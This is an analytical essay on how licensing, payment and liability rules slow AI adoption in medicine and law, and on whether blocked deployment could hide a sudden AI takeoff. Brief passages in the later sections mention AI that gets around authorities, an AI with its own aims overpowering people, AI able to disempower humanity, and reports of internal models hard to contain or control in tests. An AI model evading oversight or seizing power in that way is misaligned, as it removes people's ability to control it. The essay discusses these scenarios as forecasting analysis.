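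Better handling of Asian languages may have had a broader effect. Microsoft gives it as one reason for strong growth in Asia in early 2026. In the next quarter, use rose again, from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan and from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea. The leading chatbots were already available in both countries, so the improvement raised their quality rather than removing a legal barrier. Rises of 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points in a quarter are fast for a whole country, but far slower than the rise in telehealth when Medicare changed its rules during the pandemic.

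## What changes when a licensed profession or a regulator lets AI in?

An office worker can start using a chatbot without asking anyone outside the firm. Doctors and lawyers have more rules to follow, and software that replaced them would break several at once. The best records of what happens when one of those rules is relaxed come from medicine, where AI use has mostly grown from almost nothing and stayed small, partly because the other rules still applied.

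### Four separate permissions

In American medicine, an AI system may need four kinds of permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell software as a medical device. States decide who may practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and prescribing. Courts decide who is liable for a mistake. Medicare and private health insurers decide whether to pay for what the software does.

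Because different bodies control these permissions, getting one may change very little. Suppose each of the four has a 20% chance of being granted in any year, independently of the others. Each then has a 67% chance of being granted within five years, but the chance that all four will be is only 20%. The last one takes nearly ten years on average. If use then rose quickly, people would probably credit the last permission, although the other three were just as necessary.

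### 1,614 devices and one heart test

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of the devices used generative AI, so the list lacks the models that have improved most in recent years, even though many doctors use them.

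Most devices reached the list by a route that favours small changes to existing products. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices then listed had gone through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That is much harder to show for software that does a new kind of medical work.

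The list counts what companies may sell, but insurance claims give a better idea of what doctors use. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured American adults for billing codes that cover AI software. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors and hospitals billed for it 14,133 times, for 8,272 patients, or about one in 1,900 of the insured adults. Yearly use rose roughly 20-fold, from 335 services to 6,939.

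A single heart test, which uses software to estimate from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, made up three quarters of the total. All the other AI services together came to 3,558 in six years. They included software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The FDA first authorised a system of this kind in 2018, and use didn't surge even though the system can give a diagnosis without a specialist looking at the image.

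Medicare's figures are larger but follow a similar pattern. The number of its patients who received AI-enabled care rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, according to a report by the consultancy Manatt Health described in *AI-related Medicare claims are on the rise* (DeSilva, 2025). The 2023 figure is still well under 1% of the people Medicare covers.

Payment seems to explain much of doctors' choice of devices. Manatt Health's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* notes that the heart test got its billing codes in June 2018, more than two years before the next group of AI services. An AI tool that looks for weak heart function in an electrocardiogram got its code only in January 2023, but it was still the second most used AI service in Medicare over the whole period from 2018 to 2023.

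That looks like a local jump after a payment barrier fell. But claims data can't record a service that has no code, so some hospitals may have been using the tool unbilled before 2023. All these studies likewise miss AI that is built into scanners or that hospitals buy from their own budgets, so they probably understate total use by a lot.

A billing code doesn't guarantee payment either. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* reports that only two AI algorithms had a permanent code by late 2024. Others had temporary codes, which let doctors record that they used a service but don't oblige anyone to pay for it, according to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*. Radiologists billed Medicare for 83,392 AI services between 2018 and 2023, and Medicare refused 52.6% of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.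 That refusal rate gives hospitals a good reason not to buy the software.

The International AI Safety Report puts common use a further three to five years after accuracy in research. This looks optimistic for medical AI that needs separate approval and payment. Five years after the heart test got its billing codes, it was still rare among privately insured patients, although only people with suspected heart disease would need it.

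### A tool that needed no permission

Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases, spread much more widely than most of the devices on the FDA's list. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although the FDA had not cleared it. It only sent alerts, so a doctor or nurse still made every decision and nobody needed a new kind of licence. It came with the records system hospitals already had, and they didn't bill patients for it.

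Independent testing came after the model was in wide use. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180, including only 22 of the 66 with sepsis.

So a medical AI tool can spread quickly when it faces no barriers, even if it doesn't work well. Had the model needed the permissions that slow other products, someone would have had to do the Michigan test earlier. A hospital that had switched the model on counted as a user even if its nurses had learned to ignore the alerts.

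### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has probably gone further than any other state in letting software do work that the law usually reserves for doctors. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service from the company Doctronic. A renewal costs $4, and the service covers about 190 medicines, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or refer the patient to one of the company's doctors. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

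The permission is a "regulatory mitigation agreement", under which the state waives particular rules for one named company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice by the office, and that the state can end it at any time for any reason. It binds only Utah. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's service therefore depends partly on the FDA not changing its position.

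The pilot reduces the doctor's role in stages. At first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Once doctors have checked 250 requests in a group of medicines, the company can ask the state to move that group to the next stage. Doctors then review the next 1,000 requests after the renewals have gone to the pharmacy. After that, the system refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it. The state originally required 250 checks across all medicines, so with ten groups, for example, the revised per-group rule would require 2,500.

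Progress in Utah's pilot has been slow. It was still in its first phase seven months after it started, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so for at least that long, having AI renew prescriptions without a doctor was still only a plan. Use has also been light. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, about 260 a month in a state of roughly 3.5 million people, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

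Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement between its system and human doctors. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97% is the share of recommendations that at least one of the two doctors thought appropriate, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

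The AI was also cautious. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it declined to renew could have gone ahead, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. Approving more would increase use but presumably also let through more mistakes.

The company reports no adverse events, and the state had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is not very reassuring because the numbers are small. Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200. The state has since begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, reports that in 13 of the reviewed renewals both doctors disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns.

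Some critics object that the system may lack patient information it needs. Some of the medicines on its list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI has access to test results or doctors' notes. If it doesn't, better reasoning could not fully make up for the missing information.

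The profession's regulator opposed the pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused but set up a joint working group with the board. Utah could overrule the board because its legislature had given another office the power to waive rules, with the agreement of the state's licensing division. The pilot might never have begun in a state where the medical board itself had to consent.

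### Has anyone followed Utah?

So far the clearest spread has been inside Utah. The state has approved two more companies to renew prescriptions, and another, Nolla Health, to diagnose and treat mild acne with creams. At first two doctors must approve every prescription that Nolla's system writes. In October 2026 the state signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, mention about 40 further proposals.

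Other states have done more to prepare for clinical AI than to permit it. Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have programmes for waiving rules, but the law firm Hooper Lundy describes authority over clinical AI in those states as unsettled. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

Two groups are circulating model bills that would cover several permissions at once. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would define liability, billing codes and insurance requirements, and would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft submitted to a network of mostly conservative state legislators, would make AI a recognised type of healthcare provider. Neither bill is close to passing in many states yet, but if many states passed a package like either one in the same year, that could be the kind of shared trigger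 that produces a jump in the total.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill in October 2026 under which Medicare would test payments for AI systems that do clinical work without a clinician. Medicare comes closest to being able to change American medicine nationwide at once, as telehealth showed in 2020. But payment would not license an AI system in a state that requires a doctor, so the effect would still reach states at different times, depending on their laws.

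Under a draft law that Utah published on 24 November, AI could still act before a clinician's review only under one of the state's temporary agreements. The law would also treat whoever controls such a system, including its developer, as a healthcare provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. That would settle a liability question on which courts have had almost no cases. I expect it would attract some cautious hospitals and frighten off some small developers.

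### Lawyers, insurers and drones

American states generally allow only lawyers to practise law, and most also allow only lawyers to own law firms. Utah's supreme court opened a trial programme in August 2020 that could waive both rules for approved businesses. Arizona's supreme court abolished the ownership rule from January 2021.

By early 2025 Arizona had licensed more than 100 law firms with outside owners, including one that belongs to the accounting company KPMG. Outside investors can pay for better software, but the firms still need lawyers to do the legal work, because the reform didn't allow software to advise clients on its own authority. Utah's programme could in principle allow that, but the state later tightened its terms and the number of participants fell. Neither reform seems to have produced large numbers of automated lawyers.

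Some states are adding requirements for human judgement. In March 2026 Washington State barred health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Only a licensed or qualified health professional may refuse a request to approve treatment in advance. The restriction covers refusals, so insurers could presumably still automate approvals.

Drone regulation shows the difference between granting exceptions and changing the general rule. Since 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration has required pilots of small commercial drones to keep the aircraft in sight unless they have a waiver. Operators apply for waivers individually, so permission spreads gradually even though one national agency controls it. In August 2025, the agency proposed a standing rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, which would open the same route to every qualified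 operator on the same date. Utah's agreements resemble the waivers, while a law that recognised AI as a healthcare provider would resemble the standing rule.

### Signing what the machine produced

Professionals can use AI without waiting for any of these reforms. A doctor can let software draft a note, a letter or a treatment plan, then read it and sign it. The law treats the result as the doctor's own work, so nobody needs a new licence or billing code, and the doctor's ordinary malpractice insurance may well cover it.

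Even Utah's pilot works partly this way. Every renewal goes out under the name and licence of a doctor, who either approves it directly or has approved the protocol that the AI follows. What is legally new is that a doctor can cover thousands of prescriptions by signing one protocol.

This kind of use is already common. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. HIT Consultant (2026) reports 79% adoption of software that listens to appointments and writes the notes, though this probably counts organisations that use it somewhere, not the share of appointments. AI services with their own bill were much rarer, although the insurance claims measure something different from these figures. Only about one privately insured patient in 1,900 had received such a service by the end of 2023.

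When a professional must sign off on AI's work, a sudden legal change can lead to a gradual rise in AI use as checking gets faster. A hypothetical clinic receives 60 renewal requests an hour and has one doctor to handle them. Without AI, each request takes the doctor six minutes, so the clinic handles ten an hour. If AI prepares the file and the doctor needs only two minutes to check it, the clinic handles 30. At 30 seconds a check, it handles all 60 in half an hour.

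If the state stops requiring the signature while checks still take two minutes, output immediately doubles from 30 to 60. If checks take 30 seconds by then, output doesn't change, because the clinic was already meeting all the demand. The faster the checks are when the law changes, the less the change raises output.

A 30-second check may be inadequate, and Utah's draft law tries to stop providers from approving AI outputs without properly reviewing them. It would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample wouldn't count, nor would a review by someone with too many outputs or too little time to judge them. A strict rule like this protects patients if the AI makes mistakes that a careful reviewer would catch. It also limits how far AI use can grow gradually while review is required, so if the AI later became good enough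 to work alone, abolishing the review would cause a bigger jump.

Fear of lawsuits affects how carefully people check. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Without AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. The figure was 72.9% when the radiologist missed a bleed that an AI had flagged, but it fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Doctors who expect juries to reason like this have a motive to go along with the AI, even when their own judgement is better.

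In a second experiment, however, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The safest course in court may therefore be to do the whole job before consulting the AI, which saves no time. Both experiments used invented cases, and real jurors hear from experts and deliberate together.

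Lawyers have similarly learned that they are responsible for what they sign. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but faulted the lawyers for signing work they hadn't checked and then standing by it.

Much of this use leaves no public trace. A brief or a medical note carries the professional's name however much of it they wrote, and the bill usually looks the same. Official counts of approved devices, licensed AI providers and paid claims can therefore stay close to zero in a profession where AI already drafts much of the work.

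## Could blocked deployment hide a takeoff until it is sudden?

Official counts can miss AI's use in a single profession, and AI might become extremely powerful before it has much effect on national output. Researchers have argued about this since Christiano predicted a "slow" takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

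World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even this slow takeoff would be very fast by comparison, requiring growth of 18.9% a year for four years. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be enormously useful, so the economy should grow at an extraordinary rate for some years before the most powerful systems exist. That would give governments plenty of warning.

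One argument for a sudden takeoff is that today's AI systems need years to spread through an economy, whereas a vastly superhuman one might organise its own deployment in days, so output could stay flat and then leap. Christiano replied that systems of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to deploy. If today's AI takes ten years to reach most firms and some future system takes a month, a system in between should take about a year, and people would see growth speeding up.

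That reply works for delays that shrink as AI improves, such as the time firms spend correcting a chatbot's mistakes. It works less well for laws like New York's rule about keeping a hand on the wheel, which is as strict for an excellent driverless car as for a bad one.

### Output that stays on trend

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in a long online chat. Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expected world output to stay on trend until shortly before that happened.

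Yudkowsky thought that law and bureaucracy cause most of the delay in putting useful things to work. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. Flawless translation software would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. Governments could make the world much richer by letting more people migrate and build houses, but they refuse, and he expected them to refuse houses built by AI as well. He thought output would rise well above its trend only when an AI could get around the authorities, and such an AI would already be dangerous.

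This is an extreme form of the threshold view, in which officials never change the rule and AI stops needing their permission.

Yudkowsky also expects AI's abilities to rise suddenly, whatever regulators do. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, but if it is 1.001 times as large, there are nearly 22,000 for every one at the start. A small improvement in the material can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into an explosion. If AI research works like this, the takeoff would be sudden with or without regulation, but regulation removes the economic warning that might have come before it.

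Christiano thought there was plenty of room to use AI in making factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and power lines. Some places might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that governments make almost exactly the same mistakes, and that every developed country, for example, rejects open borders.

Driverless cars and genetically modified crops fit Christiano's view better, since some governments allowed them while others refused. Governments sometimes all refuse the same thing, as with open borders, but that doesn't seem to be the usual pattern.

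Christiano conceded that a barrier to using AI could turn gradual progress into a sudden takeoff. He said a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. But he didn't expect such a barrier in AI research, where it would matter most.

### Which sectors are open to AI?

Later that month, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discussed how much of the economy regulation closes to AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, went through American output sector by sector and found large areas where AI could expand under existing law.

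| Sector | Shulman's rough size | Why AI could expand there |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robotic factories are legal, and firms can build new ones in friendly places |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Few rules apply, and the main limit is what robots can do |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators seemed keen to allow cars as safe as human drivers |
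| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About $1 trillion | Taking orders and tracking stock are mostly legal |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Hardly any rules govern how firms write it |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could help with sales and management |

Shulman added sales and marketing, and pointed out that a licensed doctor or lawyer can carry out a machine's advice. He thought these uses could more than double output even if other sectors held growth back.

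Yudkowsky replied that existing technology already made many useful things possible that nobody on Earth was doing. Nobody had fenced off a city's roads for robotic cars that worked 99% of the time. Machine translation had improved greatly without transforming trade. He also doubted that cheaper work would always mean more of it, since Amazon couldn't ship ten times as much just because its warehouses cost a tenth as much to run.

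Shulman had answers to some of this. Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and it still had a lot of the market left to win. Past growth figures already reflect the usual bad decisions and delays, so forecasts based on them account for both. He thought AI would have a much larger effect than earlier technologies, even after the same discount for these problems.

More recent evidence supports Yudkowsky on one point, since most American firms were still not using AI in early 2026, even for office work that needs no permission. But no single decision can make all these firms start using it, so their slow adoption is more likely to spread a takeoff's effects over time than to delay them until they all arrive at once.

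*Heretical thoughts on AI*, by the economist Eli Dourado, describes obstacles that better AI would not directly fix in some of the sectors that Shulman's list mostly leaves out. Dourado argues that land-use policy holds back housing, while permits and lawsuits hold back energy projects. In transport, he blames rules such as the American ban on supersonic flight over land. In medicine, he cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 a patient, most of which he attributes to dysfunction in the industry.

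Dourado expected media to change most, because anyone can publish, but media is only about 2% of world output. Growth of 30% in media would add 0.6 percentage points to world output growth.

He wrote his essay in early 2023, and driverless cars have since received more permission than he expected for transport in general. His four sectors are large, but they exclude most of manufacturing, retail, software and finance. Dourado and Shulman could therefore both be right about the sectors they describe, and the overall effect depends on how large those sectors are.

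### How much of the economy has to be open?

A simple calculation helps here. Let *p* be the share of the economy that is open to AI, and suppose that AI makes this part grow by 30% a year while the rest grows by 2%. Total growth is then

0.30*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

| Share open to AI | Growth of the whole economy | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 14.8 |
| 29% | 10.1% | 7.2 |
| 40% | 13.2% | 5.6 |
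| 60% | 18.8% | 4.0 |

If the open part of the economy grows by 30% a year, about 60% of the economy must be open to pass Christiano's test. By a rough count, the sectors in Shulman's list made up between a quarter and a third of American output, which was then about $22 trillion a year. If only 30% of the economy were open, that part would need to grow by 58% a year, which seems possible for software but extremely hard for factories and hotels.

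Growth of 10% in world output in a single year is a less demanding sign, and Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to agreeing on it. Christiano thought this would very likely happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, but said he would feel fairly good about counting it in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it and the world wasn't just recovering from a slump. If Shulman's sectors all grew by 30%, that would be about enough to raise world output by 10%.

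The calculation assumes that the open sectors keep the same share of spending as they grow. But AI would make their products cheaper, and when a sector's prices fall, its share of spending shrinks unless people buy much more. New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) reproduces an example from the economist Luis Garicano, who estimates that we use perhaps 100 times as much light as people did in 1800, not 40,000 times as much. If light had become 40,000 times cheaper over that period, spending on it would have fallen by a factor of 400.

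Even a modest fall in the open share of the economy slows growth. If that share starts at 60% and drops by ten percentage points a year, the economy grows by 72% over four years instead of doubling. To double with the same decline, the open share would have to start at about 76%.

A sector that AI doesn't improve can limit the output of the whole economy. Coey (2025) uses a model economy that produces only houses and code, with AI raising productivity in code alone. In an extreme case, people want exactly one unit of code with each house, and 100 workers can each make one unit of either. Without AI, they make 50 pairs. If AI makes coders ten times as productive, most of them can move to building, and the economy makes about 91 pairs. At a thousand times, it makes 99.9. However good the AI becomes, output never quite doubles, because people still have to build the houses. The Gradient's *Why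 transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar argument about an economy of think-pieces and buildings.

Real people are more flexible than that. When housing is scarce and software is nearly free, they may spend their evenings in virtual worlds instead of larger living rooms. Coey warns against applying this logic too confidently and argues that abundance in some goods could make people much richer even if measured growth stagnated.

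### When a barrier changes the result of the test

One can also treat AI as an additional workforce whose output is added to that of humans. A discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers the case in which AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI's output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI's output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output. Together with ordinary human growth, this more than doubles the total over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

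Whether the takeoff counts as fast depends on how quickly AI's output grows. If it quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only half as much as humans. Total output has grown by less than 70% in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Blocked deployment can have the same effect without any change in how quickly AI improves. Suppose AI's output would triple every year if people could use it freely, but laws hold it at 10% of human output until it could have reached 300%, which takes about three years. When the laws are lifted, total output rises from 1.1 to 4 times human output as fast as suppliers can deploy the AI. If they do so within a year, a takeoff that would have been slow becomes fast.

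The laws would have to cover nearly the whole economy, though. If they covered only half of it, AI in the open half would have reached 150% of human output before the laws ended, and total output would already have more than doubled in four years, which observers would have noticed. This kind of hidden takeoff therefore requires barriers far broader than those around driverless cars or medicine, or a reason for AI companies to keep their best systems to themselves.

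### AI that could do the work and AI that does it

Christiano's test measures output, so it can't distinguish slow progress in AI from slow use of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on a particular domain grows.

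In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures capability takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to when it could do all of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and a 50% chance that it would take less than three. If AI does what its makers intend, he expected its actual use to grow from 20% of economic tasks to over 95% in around ten years. His reasons were that firms are slow to adopt new technology, workers would resist losing their jobs, and people would be cautious about handing decisions to machines.

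On these figures, AI could do everything while people still used it for only part of the work. The deployment gap would then be largest just as AI became most powerful.

Davidson sees several ways AI's impact could still be sudden. An AI company that has to choose between selling its best model and using it to build a better one may prefer to build. Once improvement slows, the company has a strong reason to sell, and several companies might start deploying superhuman systems at about the same time. Such systems might also persuade regulators to allow their use. If an AI had its own aims and could overpower people, it would not wait for permission.

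Slow reorganisation could make the change sudden even if no law blocks AI and no company keeps it secret. A firm that wants AI to do a fifth of somebody's job usually has to rearrange the other four fifths, as factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors. If AI goes from being able to do a fifth of the job to all of it within three years, many firms won't have finished rearranging. They may skip partial automation and later automate the whole job.

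Davidson put only a 15% chance on AI having an economic impact of less than $3 trillion a year, excluding its work on AI research, by the time it could disempower humanity. He reasoned that $3 trillion corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, whereas an AI that could disempower humanity could probably do more than 85% of them. But he also thought that AI able to do all cognitive tasks was unlikely before 2030, which left the economy time to catch up. Someone who expects such AI sooner should put the chance above 15%.

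### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies generally don't need anyone's permission to use their models for AI research. The work runs on their own computers, and their own staff use the models. Davidson therefore expected AI's impact to follow capability closely in AI research, even if it lagged far behind elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most detailed account so far. In October, the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

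The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some used as much as $23,000 a day, and that the company still considers humans central to AI development.

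These figures describe tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which are probably the ones that suit agents best. They also don't measure how much faster research is going. If AI took over tasks that fill 40% of a team's working time and people spent the saved hours on the rest, the team would get through about 1.7 times as much work. Its output would still be limited by how fast people could do the hardest 60%. Davidson's estimate for 40% automation was similar, at about 1.8 times.

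AI's success on tasks that take half a day or more nearly tripled in seven months, while Microsoft's estimate of the share of the world's working-age population using AI was rising by about one percentage point a quarter. AI's abilities and its public use can grow at different speeds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that accelerating progress was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

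### Models that stay inside

The companies have also begun to hold back their strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

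Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research would continue.

In this case the company that makes the AI controls the permission threshold. A model may be legal everywhere, ready to run on existing computers, and wanted by paying customers, but the public can't use it until the company decides it is safe. Few other technologies could be deployed this quickly after a single decision. The reasons for waiting are serious, however, and a model that its makers struggle to control shouldn't count fully towards the deployment gap.

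The length of the delay matters because AI is improving fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the tasks become if that rate continues while a model remains unreleased.

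| Delay before release | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |

The longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model is 27 hours, or between three and four working days. After a one-year delay, the public would go straight from that model to one with a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. Firms that had designed their procedures around checking a few days of work at a time would have to rethink them all at once.

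METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as useful in a hospital or a shop. A model also completes only half of the tasks whose length matches its time horizon, which is too unreliable for much unsupervised work.

Delays have been much shorter than a year so far. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Competitors also limit how long the public can lag behind one company's unreleased models. If a rival releases an equally good model six months later, the hidden gain is about threefold instead of tenfold. A long gap would require all the leading companies to hold back together, which an agreement or a law could bring about.

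Christiano's concession concerned a delay in using AI for research. Anthropic is now experimenting with a 14-day delay before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Neither is long enough for much unused progress to accumulate, and people can use the time to test the model. A ban that lasted for years while computing power kept growing, and then ended without conditions, would be much closer to the case Christiano described.

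### Investment, revenue and growth by late 2026

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky both made claims that we can now compare with events, though neither gave many dates. Christiano expected rapidly rising investment, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, soaring input prices and speculative rises in the value of AI companies. He expected spending, and probably revenue, to eventually reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because bureaucratic obstacles would stop AI from earning that much.

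Investment has moved a long way in the direction Christiano described. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. AI takes about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, which expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more this year as a result. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of stock trading in November, the Associated Press reported.

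Asset prices can rise sharply without an economic transformation. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in price without much effect on steel production or the supply of houses. Much of the money now going into AI is likewise a bet on revenue that may never arrive.

Revenue supports Christiano's broad view but not his specific guess. In 2021 OpenAI had just introduced Codex, an early coding assistant. Christiano guessed that it might quickly earn under $10 million a year and then double its revenue every year, reaching at most about $320 million in 2026. Coding makes up about a third of Claude's use, so investors could hardly value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion if AI coding were still such a small business. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated industry like this one. AI coding grew faster than Christiano guessed,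 but well before any takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky feared.

AI revenue is probably still far below Davidson's $3 trillion. For illustration, if investors valued Anthropic at 25 times its yearly revenue, that revenue would be $70 billion, and ten companies of that size would bring in $700 billion a year. Revenue can understate AI's value because competition passes much of the benefit to customers, but the gap is still large.

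World output is still growing at about 3% a year, close to the rate Christiano quoted in 2021. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) predicts little change for some time. Steady growth matches Yudkowsky's prediction that output would stay on trend, but it isn't yet evidence against Christiano, who expected growth to surge later.

Timing may soon become a bigger problem for Christiano's forecast. Even if annual growth rose to 18.9% on 1 January 2027, output would take until the end of 2030 to double. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a researcher led to output doubling within a single year before 2031, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test, even if AI's abilities had improved gradually. Christiano accepted a version of this argument in 2021, when he said his prediction would have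 been wrong if a full takeoff came as early as 2025.

If powerful AI arrives within a few years, world output will therefore probably give little warning. The time needed to build factories and reorganise firms may by itself remove most of that warning, and blocked deployment shortens it further.

### What economic data can warn of

Investment and input prices rise before output does. A company that expects its models to become far more useful will order chips, sign electricity contracts and bid for researchers before it sells the improved models. Shulman expected the wages of AI and hardware researchers to become extremely high as their work neared automation. But these signals reflect companies' expectations, which can be wrong, so a bubble could look much like the approach to a takeoff for several years.

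Growth in sectors already open to AI would be better evidence. If software, logistics and customer service began to grow by 30% a year while medicine and housing stayed flat, total growth might still look ordinary, but the difference between sectors would suggest how much AI use the barriers were blocking. Statisticians would have to count quantities as well as sales, because falling prices could hide much of the increase.

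Official figures also arrive late for something that changes as quickly as AI. The first estimate of a quarter's US output normally appears about a month after the quarter ends, or four months after it began. METR's time horizon more than doubles in that time.

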